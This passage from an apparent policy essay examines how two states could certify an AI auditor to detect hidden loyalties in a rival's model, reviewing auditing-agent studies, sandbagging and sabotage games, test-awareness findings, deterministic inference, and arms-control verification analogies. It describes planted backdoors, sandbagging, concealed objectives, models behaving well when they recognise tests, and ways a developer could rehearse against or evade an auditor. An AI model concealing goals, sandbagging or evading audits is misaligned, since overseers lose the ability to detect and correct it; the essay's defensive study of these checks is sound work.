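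Even the low figure is just above the 20% that was enough to deter A in the earlier example, but it would be too low if A could sometimes blame a malfunction.

Some features of the test probably make the agent look better than it is. The agent had ten guesses and was told that every target had a planted behaviour. There were no clean models, so the test could not measure its false-alarm rate. Sheshadri and colleagues also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including two with the loyalty to Russia. They note that narrow extra training changes only a small part of a model, which may make planted defects easier to find than ones that developed gradually.

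Other features of the test put the agent at a disadvantage. Anthropic has since released much stronger models than Haiku 4.5, and 25,000 tokens is a short investigation compared with what two governments could afford. The agent also had to consider every kind of misbehaviour, whereas A and B would tell theirs to look for loyalty to a government.

A planted behaviour may also be too weak for a fair test. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all 56 models showed their behaviour more than the original model did. They also released smaller versions built on Qwen 3, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of these against criteria registered in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen 3 did. Only seven passed,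 so if an agent misses the behaviour in one of the other six, that behaviour may have been too weak to find.

### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and had a model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

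When the agent had text completion but no helper model, it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs. It did use prefilling, but often with opening words that the target would probably have chosen anyway. The helper model improved the scores mainly because the agent no longer had to decide whether and how to use the tools.

A tool can also mislead the agent. Petri, an open-source auditing agent from Anthropic, turns short instructions into long test conversations with the target and scores them for worrying behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of the 50 most striking conversations. Agents that read them questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the target tries to preserve itself. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern chances to commit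 sabotage, which few of the AuditBench models would take.

The summaries still helped with behaviours that need a longer conversation to appear. In 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, the agent recognised models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 runs with plain chat. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with plain chat.

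Honesty steering was the most harmful tool. It takes a pattern that researchers derived by comparing honest with dishonest answers and adds it to the target's activations. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these confessions. An inspection that relied on this tool could easily produce false accusations against A.

In other runs the agent had the right evidence and misread it. For a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. For a model that becomes increasingly cheerful during a conversation, Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook the cheerfulness for flattery. An agent inspecting A's model might likewise see it become unusually attentive to who operates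 a power grid and conclude that it has learned a lot about energy.

A and B therefore can't choose tools by how well each works alone. They would have to test the complete agent with and without each tool, because removing one may improve it. They would also need to include models whose defects are hard to find. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest class of models but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on the models trained more strongly not to confess. If the states tested only easy models, they would certify tools that make the agent worse at finding a well-hidden loyalty.

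### People and agents on the same target

The closest comparison between people and agents comes from a game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They had trained a model on invented documents about a fictitious study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the automated graders used in training. The model learned to exploit most of these preferences, for instance by putting chocolate into recipes, and to conceal its reason for doing so. Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective.

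Later that year, Anthropic's researchers gave the same target to an auditing agent that could chat with it, search the training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent solved the task in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its first idea. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

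Four teams are too few to confirm that people did much better than the agents. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The single agent's success rate falls below this range, and the combined agents' rate falls within it. The agents also had an advantage over the teams, because Anthropic had used this same target while developing the agents.

Anthropic built two more agents that worked under easier conditions. One writes tests for a behaviour that somebody has already named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other searches broadly for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

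An inspection of A's model would fall between the named behaviour and the open search, because B can name the loyalty it fears but doesn't know which users or topics would trigger it. The 88% is therefore too high for B, especially if the loyalty appears in only one reply in ten million.

In 2025, agents succeeded only if they could search the target's training data or use a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data, but a newer result partly supersedes that finding. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built an agent on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave it a new tool. The tool consists of two models that start as copies of the target. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the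 rebuilt activation more accurate.

With this tool, the agent could find the root cause without any training data, which matters because A may refuse to hand over its data even to a sealed machine. It is unclear how much better the agent is than its predecessors, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different auditor model and different software, and adjusted the marking rules to credit evidence from inside the model. They therefore warn against comparing their results directly with the 13% and 42%.

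More access did not always help this agent either. It did better with only the early part of the training data than with all of it. When it had all the data, it mostly searched the later stages of training, where it expected to find the problem, but the incriminating documents were in the early part.

### When an opposing team prepares the models

None of the targets so far were made by people trying to beat a particular auditor. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, set up by the UK AI Security Institute, in which they were. Sandbagging is when a model hides what it can do. One team trained five models from Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them did worse than they could on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd, harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of three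 or four people then had to say which models were sandbagging.

After 160 hours of work, or 32 hours per model, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three clean ones. They could question the models, prompt them in different ways and apply probes to their activations. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagging model on many tests, but the models' harmless habits also triggered them.

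The auditors then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, including the one the auditors had missed. But some clean models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors ultimately judged two of the five models correctly, while guessing would have averaged two and a half.

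Taylor and colleagues consider the setup representative of a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, which A might be. They also caution that detection rates can't be estimated from one team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game. The method that worked best would be hard to adapt to detecting a loyalty, because a capability test has correct answers to train on, and nobody has a list of correct answers to questions about A's border. The false alarms are more likely to carry over to A's case. Experienced people with plenty of time accused every clean model because each had something strange about it, and A's model will have strange habits too.

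### A person reading the agent's results

People did much better in January 2026, when the targets did not hide anything and an agent had already produced the conversations to review. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two clean versions. They ran Petri with the settings the company uses before releasing a model, which produced about 2,100 conversations from some 700 instructions. One researcher then sorted all five models correctly within the two hours he was given.

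Petri's own report identified only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. Petri had also recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, and its summaries of individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage. It lost these findings when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report and a set of average scores. All five models misbehaved somewhat more than the commercial Claude models, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

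This is a problem for an auditor in a sealed machine that may release only one bit, because that auditor has to do the step that failed. The agreed program could instead raise an alarm whenever any single conversation scores above a limit. B would lose less evidence, but A would face more false alarms unless the program repeated the conversation first.

Two of the three saboteurs would not have triggered an alarm, which weakens the case for bringing in specialists only after one. Having specialists read a random sample of the clean cases would help a little, but in this game, reading the highest-scoring conversations in each case would have been far more useful.

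The exercises differ in so many ways that they do not settle whether people or agents are better inspectors.

| Exercise | Auditor | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, 2025 | Four teams of people | One defective model | Three teams found the objective |
| Same target, 2025 | Agent with training data and interpretability tools | One defective model | 13% of single runs, 42% when combined |
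| Sandbagging, 2025 | One team, 160 hours and then 80 more | Two defective and three clean, prepared by opponents | One of five right, then two of five |
| Sabotage, 2026 | Agent alone | Three defective and two clean, without concealment | One saboteur of three identified |
| Sabotage, 2026 | One researcher with the agent's results, two hours | The same five models | Five of five right |

People had both the best and the worst result in the table, and the biggest difference between the two tests was how hard the targets' defects were to detect. Only the hidden-objective test was given to people and agents separately, and the two groups worked under different conditions. The sabotage game does compare an agent with and without a person on the same models, and its results favour keeping a person involved.

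On the narrower task of explaining what individual features inside a model represent, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that an agent outscored human experts, 82% to 58%, and a simple automated method scored 84%. They took this as weak evidence that such scores have a ceiling. Explaining a feature is also only a small part of finding a loyalty.

### What interpretability pipelines add

In AuditBench, the best tools needed no access to the target's activations. This would suit A, and it would let the two states certify the finished auditor instead of a recipe for making one. A would still have to allow more than ordinary chat access, because text completion and prefilling bypass the usual chat format.

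Some interpretability tools found defects that plain chat missed. On one model that argues against regulating AI, plain chat succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and an activation reader raised it to 14. However, prefilling and text completion with a helper model each reached 15.

In one test on behaviours that nobody planted, tools that read a model's activations did not help agents predict what the model would do. Anthropic describes an automated system called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and tests explanations for it by changing the prompt. Agents then had to predict how such a change would affect the model's answer. Agents with the tools predicted no better than agents that had only read the conversation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether any advantage a tool shows on planted behaviours carries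 over to natural ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' new tool may be useful for explaining a model's odd habits. It helped the agent connect a habit with its cause, though it did not help it discover many more habits. When the target put chocolate into a recipe, the tool's descriptions of its activations mentioned known biases of reward models. A and B would argue about the causes of such behaviour. If A's model favoured A's view of the border, the descriptions might show whether it was repeating what it had read or pursuing an aim it had learned to conceal.

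However, B could not base an accusation on these descriptions, because they sometimes contain plainly false details, such as the title of a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims that recur at several points in the text are more often true. The results also depend on which layer of the model the tool reads. At a later layer, the descriptions included some of the target's habits but no longer included their common cause.

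For now, it seems sensible for the states to certify an agent that works through conversation and to add a pipeline only if it improves detection on hard targets in their own trial. If the agent finds favouritism and there is a dispute over whether it was intentional, the pipeline could supply a lead for people or programs to check.

### Audits of the newest models

AI companies now use auditing agents routinely. Anthropic reports using them for the system cards of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describe its tests of each new model. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model was its most aligned so far on an automated behavioural audit. That ranking compares models with one another, so readers would need to know what share of planted defects the same audit catches to judge how much the ranking should reassure them.

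People still do part of the work. In a 2026 study of harmful behaviour by AI agents, researchers at Anthropic thought up the scenarios themselves, ran them on leading models with Petri and then continued by hand.

None of these later studies repeated AuditBench with a stronger investigator. Its 35.5% and 58.0% therefore remain the broadest public figures, though they describe a small model and probably understate what a good agent could do in late 2026. The finding that an agent needs the training data no longer holds for the better agents of 2026. A weak investigator may not be the cause of the low scores on the hardest targets, so a stronger one may not raise them much.

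One possible cause is that the agents depend on the target model revealing the defect in what it says. *How to train your model organism* (2026) had an auditing agent search for biases planted in models for a clinical setting. Without interpretability tools, the agent's success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model stated its bias. If a model never mentions a loyalty, the auditor would have to detect it from the model's behavior by comparing many answers. Treutlein and colleagues say they have not seen their current agents do this kind of comparison effectively.

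### A state that prepares for the auditor

A capable model may also notice that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) states that no existing test model reliably and strategically evades audits. The AuditBench models keep quiet because they were trained to, whether or not they recognise an audit. Their scores therefore don't show how well an auditing agent would do against a model that changes its behaviour when it recognises an audit.

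Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in the activations of Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, they found such signs in more than 5% of conversations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said that it suspected a test. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the signs became rarer or stayed as common. B's secret scenarios, with real details about its grid operator, might therefore expose defects that an auditor's standard questions would miss.

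A's engineers could also adjust their model themselves to evade the auditor, and no study has tested a target whose developer could practise against the finished auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models against an automated questioner, but a different agent later examined them. The team in the British game prepared its models to mislead human auditors, who could change their approach. A certified agent cannot change its approach, so if A has a copy, A can keep adjusting its model until the agent finds nothing.

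B should therefore insist on another trial before it accepts a certificate. The organiser would give an opposing team a copy of the frozen agent, a realistic amount of computing power and several months to prepare disloyal models. If the agent catches 80% of ordinary planted loyalties but only 30% of those designed to evade it, the certificate should state both figures, and B should base its decisions on the 30%.

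## Whether the same software gives the same verdict

Suppose the certified agent clears A's model on Monday. B asks for a second inspection, and on Tuesday the same agent, on the same machine, reports that the same weights contain a loyalty. Nobody has changed a file, and the attestations from both days are valid. Freezing the configuration doesn't prevent this, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

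Two runs can match at three levels. They have identical arithmetic if every number the chips compute, including the random numbers, is the same to the last bit. They have an identical transcript if the agent and the target exchange the same words, and an identical verdict if both find loyalty or both find none. Identical arithmetic guarantees an identical transcript, and also an identical verdict if ordinary code turns the transcript into the verdict. The reverse does not hold, because the last digits of a calculation can differ without changing a word, and two quite different conversations can expose the same loyalty.

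Measurement science distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people measure the same thing with the same procedure and equipment, in the same place and within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when some of these conditions change, for instance when another laboratory uses its own equipment. The Monday and Tuesday inspections test repeatability. If B repeated the inspection in a neutral data centre with different chips and staff, that would test reproducibility.

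A and B care most about the verdict, but it is easier to check whether the arithmetic is identical. A program can compare two lists of numbers, and if lists that should match differ, there was a fault or someone tampered with a machine.

### Where the differences come from

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the software then picks a token at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures it uses a random number generator, which always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, called the seed.

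At temperature zero, a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

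The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. AI chips split long sums into parts, and their software chooses the split according to the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together. On a public service, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model at that moment. Thinking Machines found that the server gives the same results whenever it handles the same set of requests.

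A sealed machine has no other users, which removes most of this problem. But an agent that holds many conversations in parallel creates its own batches, and their size depends on when each reply or tool result arrives.

A tiny difference in rounding can change a whole conversation. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and again in changing batches. The two outputs for each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first different token, most pairs had almost nothing in common. The effect is greater for an agent, because one different question leads to a different answer and then to a different line of investigation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of agents that repair software and found that runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the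 text.

Setting the temperature to zero to switch off randomness did not make these agents consistent. One agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks in each of ten runs at that setting. It could also make them worse, as with the model DeepSWE, which solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature but 20.4% at zero. A and B would therefore do better to keep the temperature that works best and fix the random seed.

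The software around the agent also adds variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, lists retries, time limits, slow tools and loose scoring rules among the causes. If the agent gives up on a tool after 30 seconds, the same inspection can go differently on a slightly slower machine. The agreed program should therefore limit tokens or computing steps instead of seconds.

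### Making the arithmetic repeat

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating a model's computation exactly, with a remedy for each.

| Source of variation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The software uses random numbers on purpose | Record the seeds and use them again |
| Some models choose which of their parts to use according to the other requests in the batch | Repeat whole batches |
| Rounding errors depend on the order of additions | Calculate with integers, or use fully deterministic computing equipment |
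| A result exceeds the largest number the format allows | Let the number wrap around, as an odometer does |
| Two systems round differently | Agree on one rounding procedure |
| A chip makes a random error | Repeat the calculations that disagree |

The fourth obstacle is that when software caps results at a largest number, the order of operations can change the answer. If the cap is 127, then (127 + 50) − 50 gives 77, while 127 + (50 − 50) gives 127. Random errors are another concern, and Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to one and up to thirty memory errors per billion hours of operation. At the higher rate, 1,000 devices running for a month would have about a 2% chance of one error. Those studies date from 2011 and 2015 and cover only memory, so today's AI chips may have more errors.

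Using integers solves the rounding problem because adding them is exact in any order. However, most models use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and converting a model to integers changes it slightly. Converting the auditor does little harm if A and B certify the converted version. If A's model is converted, the verdict applies to the converted copy rather than the original, as it does with compression.

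The MIRI design, in which each state brings its own devices and compares results, needs exact repetition because small numerical differences between devices would cause disputes, and any freedom in the output could be used to hide messages. Under this design, A would track everything that affects rounding. Most of it stays constant while a model runs, so A would mainly have to log the batch size or store whole batches. The evaluation room could then add the numbers in the original order, even on different chips.

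Other teams have changed the software that runs the model. Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, which are routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical with these kernels. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds.

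Others have measured larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, and the batch-invariant mode slowed all of them even though only one had to be deterministic. Throughput fell by 56%, from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report losses of up to 74%.

These slowdowns are bearable for an inspection. The exchange of 10 million tokens that took 14 hours on a graphics chip in the earlier example would take 32 hours if the chip ran 56% slower and 54 hours if it ran 74% slower. The burden would be much greater if B wanted to recompute its hospitals' ordinary traffic, because A would have to slow down its whole service.

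Faster methods exist for that case. *CoRun* processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests, so the chip always splits its sums the same way. Zhao and colleagues measured 15% to 324% higher throughput with *CoRun* than with batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* lets the model generate text quickly, then recomputes each block of recent tokens in a fixed format. If the two results differ, it goes back to the last matching token. More than half of the requests never required this.

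### Checking that it does repeat

Baker and colleagues consider exact repetition feasible with fairly simple methods. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, September 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, and its results suggest that exact repetition is feasible but easy to get wrong. The tests varied the batches, how the software split the prompt, and whether it reused earlier results. On a Llama model, three of the four deterministic setups matched in every comparison. On a small Gemma model, all four failed in every kind of test, and one setup matched in only 5 of 384 comparisons between text processed all at once and text processed token by token.

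A and B therefore could not assume that software which reproduces its results exactly on the test models will do the same on A's secret model. Before each inspection, the sealed machine should run a few conversations several times under different conditions and compare the logits.

Qin and colleagues also built their own system and proved mathematically that such conditions can't change its logits. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though it was slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang. The proof assumes that some parts work correctly, such as the compiler that translates the code for the chip.

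Most of these guarantees concern repeatability. Zhao and colleagues exclude other chip types, software versions and number formats, as well as other ways of dividing the work among chips. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking a model's outputs by recomputing them, points out that real services often mix several types of chip and software. To reproduce an inspection elsewhere, B will need either the same chips and software, integer arithmetic, or a full record of the order of additions.

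### One run or five

Even with perfect records, the verdict depends on which seed the states used. The best tool setting in AuditBench found the planted behaviour in 58% of runs. If two inspectors each run such an agent once on a disloyal model, with different seeds and a 58% chance of success per run, one finds the disloyalty and the other misses it in 2 × 0.58 × 0.42 = 48.7% of cases. At least one of five independent runs finds it in 1 − 0.42⁵ = 98.7% of cases.

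The second figure is probably too optimistic, because a 58% average can also come from a mix of easy and hard models. For example, the agent might catch half of the models in every run and the other half in only 16% of runs.

| | Every model caught in 58% of runs | Half always caught, half in 16% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two single runs disagree | 48.7% | 13.4% |
| At least one success in 5 runs | 98.7% | 79.1% |
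| At least one success in 20 runs | over 99.9% | 98.5% |

The inspectors in the second column agree far more often, but repeating the inspection helps them less. A would also try to build the hard kind of model, and five runs succeed on those only 58% of the time.

Real agents behave more like the second column. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent running on the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of programming tasks in a single run, 76.2% at least once in five runs, and 49.1% in all five. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 99.4% at least once and 10.3% all five times. Inspections may differ from programming, but some hidden behaviours are clearly much harder to find than others.

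Mustahsan and colleagues propose measuring this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from an agent doing better or worse on the same task. The intraclass correlation is 0 for the first column of the table and 0.72 for the second. On the hardest level of a test for AI assistants, they measured 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5.

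They treat a high value as a sign of reliability, which makes sense for comparing two agents. For B, a high value is also a warning that the misses are concentrated in certain models and that more runs on those models will not help much. The organiser of the proficiency test should therefore run the agent several times on each model and publish the results for each. If the organiser only wants the average, it should spread the same number of runs over more models. In one example from Mustahsan and colleagues, four runs on each of 100 tasks gave a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of ten tasks.

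Extra runs also add false alarms, just as extra auditors do. If each run falsely flags 5% of clean models, five independent runs would flag 22.6% of them at least once, so the agreed program would have to re-examine each alarm before reporting it.

The states can get several different runs and still repeat each one exactly if they use five different seeds and record them all. Using the same seed five times would give the same run each time.

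### Repeating a mistake

An auditor that reported "no loyalty found" for every model would be perfectly repeatable and reproducible, but it would miss every loyalty that existed. Qin and colleagues define a system as deterministic if the same prompt and the same initial state of the random generator always lead to the same logits and tokens, with the model and setup held fixed. They similarly note that a system can meet this definition and still compute something different from what the model should produce.

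Fixing the seed makes the agent repeat some mistakes. Suppose B inspects an unchanged model every week for a year, with the same seed and the same questions. If the agent misses the loyalty in the first week, it will miss it every week, and B's 52 clean verdicts will be no better evidence than one. A has the same problem with a false alarm, which will recur each time A asks for a repeat.

Repeating an audit exactly can show that the machine ran the agreed program correctly. To find out whether the verdict is true, the states have to change something, such as the seed, the questions or the auditor.

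### Rehearsing the inspection

Exact repetition also helps a state that wants to cheat. If A has the auditing agent, the seed and the questions, it can run the whole inspection itself and learn the verdict before B asks for one.

A would not need much skill to exploit this. If the agent misses 42% of disloyal models in a single run, and its chances are the same for each version of A's model, A would need to train about 2.4 versions on average to get one that passes. A could discard the others without B learning of them. The detection rate on the certificate would then be almost meaningless, because it describes models that nobody had selected for passing.

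An honest state would also want to rehearse, because it could discover that a harmless behaviour of its model triggers the auditor, and fix this or warn B before the inspection. B can't easily allow honest rehearsal and forbid dishonest rehearsal, since both happen in A's own data centres.

B could let A examine the auditor only in a jointly guarded room and limit the number of runs. A could test the auditor there on models it brings, but it couldn't try thousands of versions. A's experts would learn less about the auditor, and A would probably want to know why B insists on the limit.

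### Drawing the seed late

The easiest protection is to choose the seeds only after A has committed to its model. A first sends the hash of the weights. Then A and B each send a secret random number to the sealed machine, which combines the two into the seeds. As long as one of the numbers is truly random and neither state can see the other's before sending its own, neither can steer the result. After the inspection, the machine can publish the seeds so that both states can check the run.

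The seeds should not come from the hash itself, although that would be simpler. If they did, A could keep making insignificant changes to the weights and computing the new hash until the resulting seeds produced a clean verdict in its own test runs. Baker and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a scheme that would use records' hashes to choose which ones to store.

With late seeds, A can no longer know the verdict beforehand, but it can still estimate its chances by running the public agent many times. It could then choose the version of its model that the agent catches least often. Suppose the agent catches that version in 5% of runs. Five independent runs would catch it 22.6% of the time, and 50 runs would catch it 92.3% of the time. B can therefore make up for a low detection rate with more runs, if it can sort out the additional false alarms. More runs won't help if A has a version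 that the agent never catches.

Late seeds reduce openness very little. Both states still know the auditor and can check everything afterwards, though even an honest A can't be sure beforehand that it will pass.

### Secret questions and secret auditors

B can make rehearsal harder by keeping its scenarios secret until they enter the sealed machine. A could practise on its own scenarios, but it would not know which power company B's scenarios describe or what the supposed client asks for. The agent that uses B's scenarios could stay public.

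A would have to accept questions it has not read. B might have written some of them to make a clean model look disloyal, or to test for something outside the agreement. The certificate would also be less informative, because the agent's scores came from different scenarios. A could not repeat the inspection at home afterwards and could only ask for a repeat inside another sealed machine.

B could restore some of this openness by sending A a hash of its scenarios before the inspection and revealing the scenarios two years later, once it has replaced them. A could then see whether B had asked fair questions, though too late to prevent a false accusation. If B trusts the organiser of the proficiency test, the organiser could also run the scenarios on clean models and tell A only the false-alarm rate.

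A secret auditor, as in the arrangement with separate auditors, gives A even less to rehearse against but loses most of the advantages of a single agreed auditor. A can't check how often B's auditor raises false alarms or whether B built it to raise them. Other states would have little reason to believe an accusation based only on such an auditor. The secrecy could also fail without B noticing, for instance if A's intelligence service copied the auditor's weights.

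Secret questions and secret auditors both become less useful each time B uses them. If A may submit new versions of its model as often as it likes, it learns from every verdict whether its latest change helped, so it can practice on the real inspection without having a copy of it. The agreement should therefore limit the number of submissions and require a record of every failure.

For most inspections, a public agent with late seeds and secret scenarios seems the best compromise. A can study the software that handles its secrets, while B withholds only what A would need to rehearse the inspection exactly. The organiser of the certification trial could test how well this works by letting the opposing team prepare disloyal models three times: with the agent, seeds and scenarios all known, with the seeds withheld, and with both seeds and scenarios withheld. If the agent caught 10% of the models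 in the first round and 50% in the last, both states would know how much the secrecy improved detection, and A could weigh that against having to accept questions it can't read.

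## What nuclear arms control learned about instruments both sides must trust

Late seeds and secret scenarios help B only if nobody has altered the machine or the auditor that gives the verdict. Nuclear arms controllers have worked on a similar problem for more than thirty years, using radiation detectors instead of AI. They wanted an instrument that could examine a warhead and give a result that both its owner and a rival state would believe.

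### A light instead of a measurement

A treaty that counts warheads needs a way to tell a real one from a dummy. The uranium or plutonium in a warhead gives off gamma rays and neutrons, so a detector beside a closed container can reveal a lot about what is inside. The owner doesn't want to share a full record of this radiation, because it could help a rival work out the design. If the inspectors come from a state without nuclear weapons, showing them the design would also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

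The usual solution is an information barrier. The detector's electronics compare the measurement with an agreed limit inside a closed system, which shows only whether the object passed. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, call such a result an attribute. If the limit were 500 grams of plutonium, a green light would come on for both 600 grams and 4 kilograms, and the inspector could not tell the difference. Other systems compare the object with a reference warhead, the "golden copy", and show whether the two match.

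The sealed auditor's one-bit output follows the same idea and has the same drawback. As MacArthur and colleagues point out, a barrier that hides the owner's secrets well also hides the evidence that might convince the inspector that the result is true. From outside, the inspector couldn't tell the sealed auditor from a green lamp wired to a battery.

### Certification and authentication

Arms controllers therefore separate two tasks. In certification, the inspected state satisfies itself that the equipment is safe to use near its weapons and will not disclose secrets. In authentication, the inspecting state satisfies itself that the equipment works as specified, that nobody has altered it, and that its results are true. (The certificate that A and B would sign after a proficiency test is different, because both states accept it and it mostly concerns how well the auditor performs.)

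Certifying a device and authenticating it are each fairly easy alone. A could certify a device by building it in secret, and B could authenticate one by building it and never letting A touch it. When they share a device, each state wants to be the last to examine it in private, because the last to have it can change it after the other has finished checking. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, therefore counts equipment as supplied by whichever state last had sole control of it, even if that state bought it off the shelf.

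If B had the device last, it could add a hidden transmitter. If A had it last, it could try something like the attack tested on a laboratory detector in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). That attack replaced routines in a software library that the measuring program uses but left the program itself unchanged, so inspectors who compared the program with their own copy would find nothing wrong. In the paper's scenario, the altered library counts one gamma ray in ten twice during an inspection on a Friday between 2 and 3 pm. A state could then remove a tenth of the nuclear material from each of ten warheads, enough to make another one, and the detector would still register about 99% of the expected radiation (0.9 × 1.1) from each.

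### The New START routine

New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026, had detailed rules for shared equipment. If the owner declared that an object on a missile or bomber was not nuclear, inspectors could use neutron detectors to confirm this.

When the inspecting state supplied the detectors, it first had to deliver one of each model for the inspected state to buy or examine. The inspected state then had 30 days to say whether it would allow them. The earlier START I treaty also required such a delivery, according to a text from its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission.

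After approval, the inspecting state brought one to three sets to each point of entry. The inspected state's experts had up to eight hours to examine them. They could take the detectors partly apart as long as they damaged nothing and the inspecting state's representatives could watch. The sets then stayed in a secure room in the inspected state, inside tamper-proof containers from the inspecting state.

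At each inspection, the team looked for signs that someone had opened the containers. It then chose a set and had up to four hours to test it. The team took two readings of the background radiation and two of a small radioactive source. The detector's sensitivity had to be within 15% of the value measured in the laboratory. If none of the stored sets passed, the team could use a spare set it had brought.

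The inspectors chose the point to measure and watched escorts from the inspected state operate the detector. A formula determined the result. An object normally passed as non-nuclear if the detector recorded no more than *b* + 4√*b* counts, where *b* was the average background count, so a background of 100 gave a limit of 140.

The inspected state supplied some equipment, including the satellite receivers used to confirm a missile silo's position. Both states tested these receivers at two places with known coordinates, one chosen by the escorts and the other by the inspectors. The inspectors then sealed the receivers until they reached the silo.

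The weak point in these rules was storage, because the neutron detectors spent most of their time in the country being inspected. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state could get past most seals, locks and passwords unnoticed. They also note that authentication under New START mostly meant checking that the detectors responded to neutrons, with little or no search for software tampering. This may have been acceptable for a simple detector that mostly confirmed the absence of nuclear material. Measuring a warhead directly would take a more complex device, and the inspected state would have more to gain from altering it.

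### Choosing among duplicates

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that would let both states trust the same device. The states design it together and build several copies, and the inspected state certifies all of them in private. The inspecting state then picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and dismantle. The rest go into storage under both states' seals. The two states then test the chosen copy together and use it.

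The inspecting state never handles the device chosen for use alone, so it can't add a transmitter. The inspected state could alter some copies, but it doesn't know which will go to the inspecting state's laboratory. Its cheating succeeds if the copy in use is altered and every copy sent to the laboratory is clean. With ten copies and one sent to the laboratory, its best chance is 5/10 × 5/9 = 28%, from altering five. If two are sent, its best chance falls to 17.5%, from altering three.

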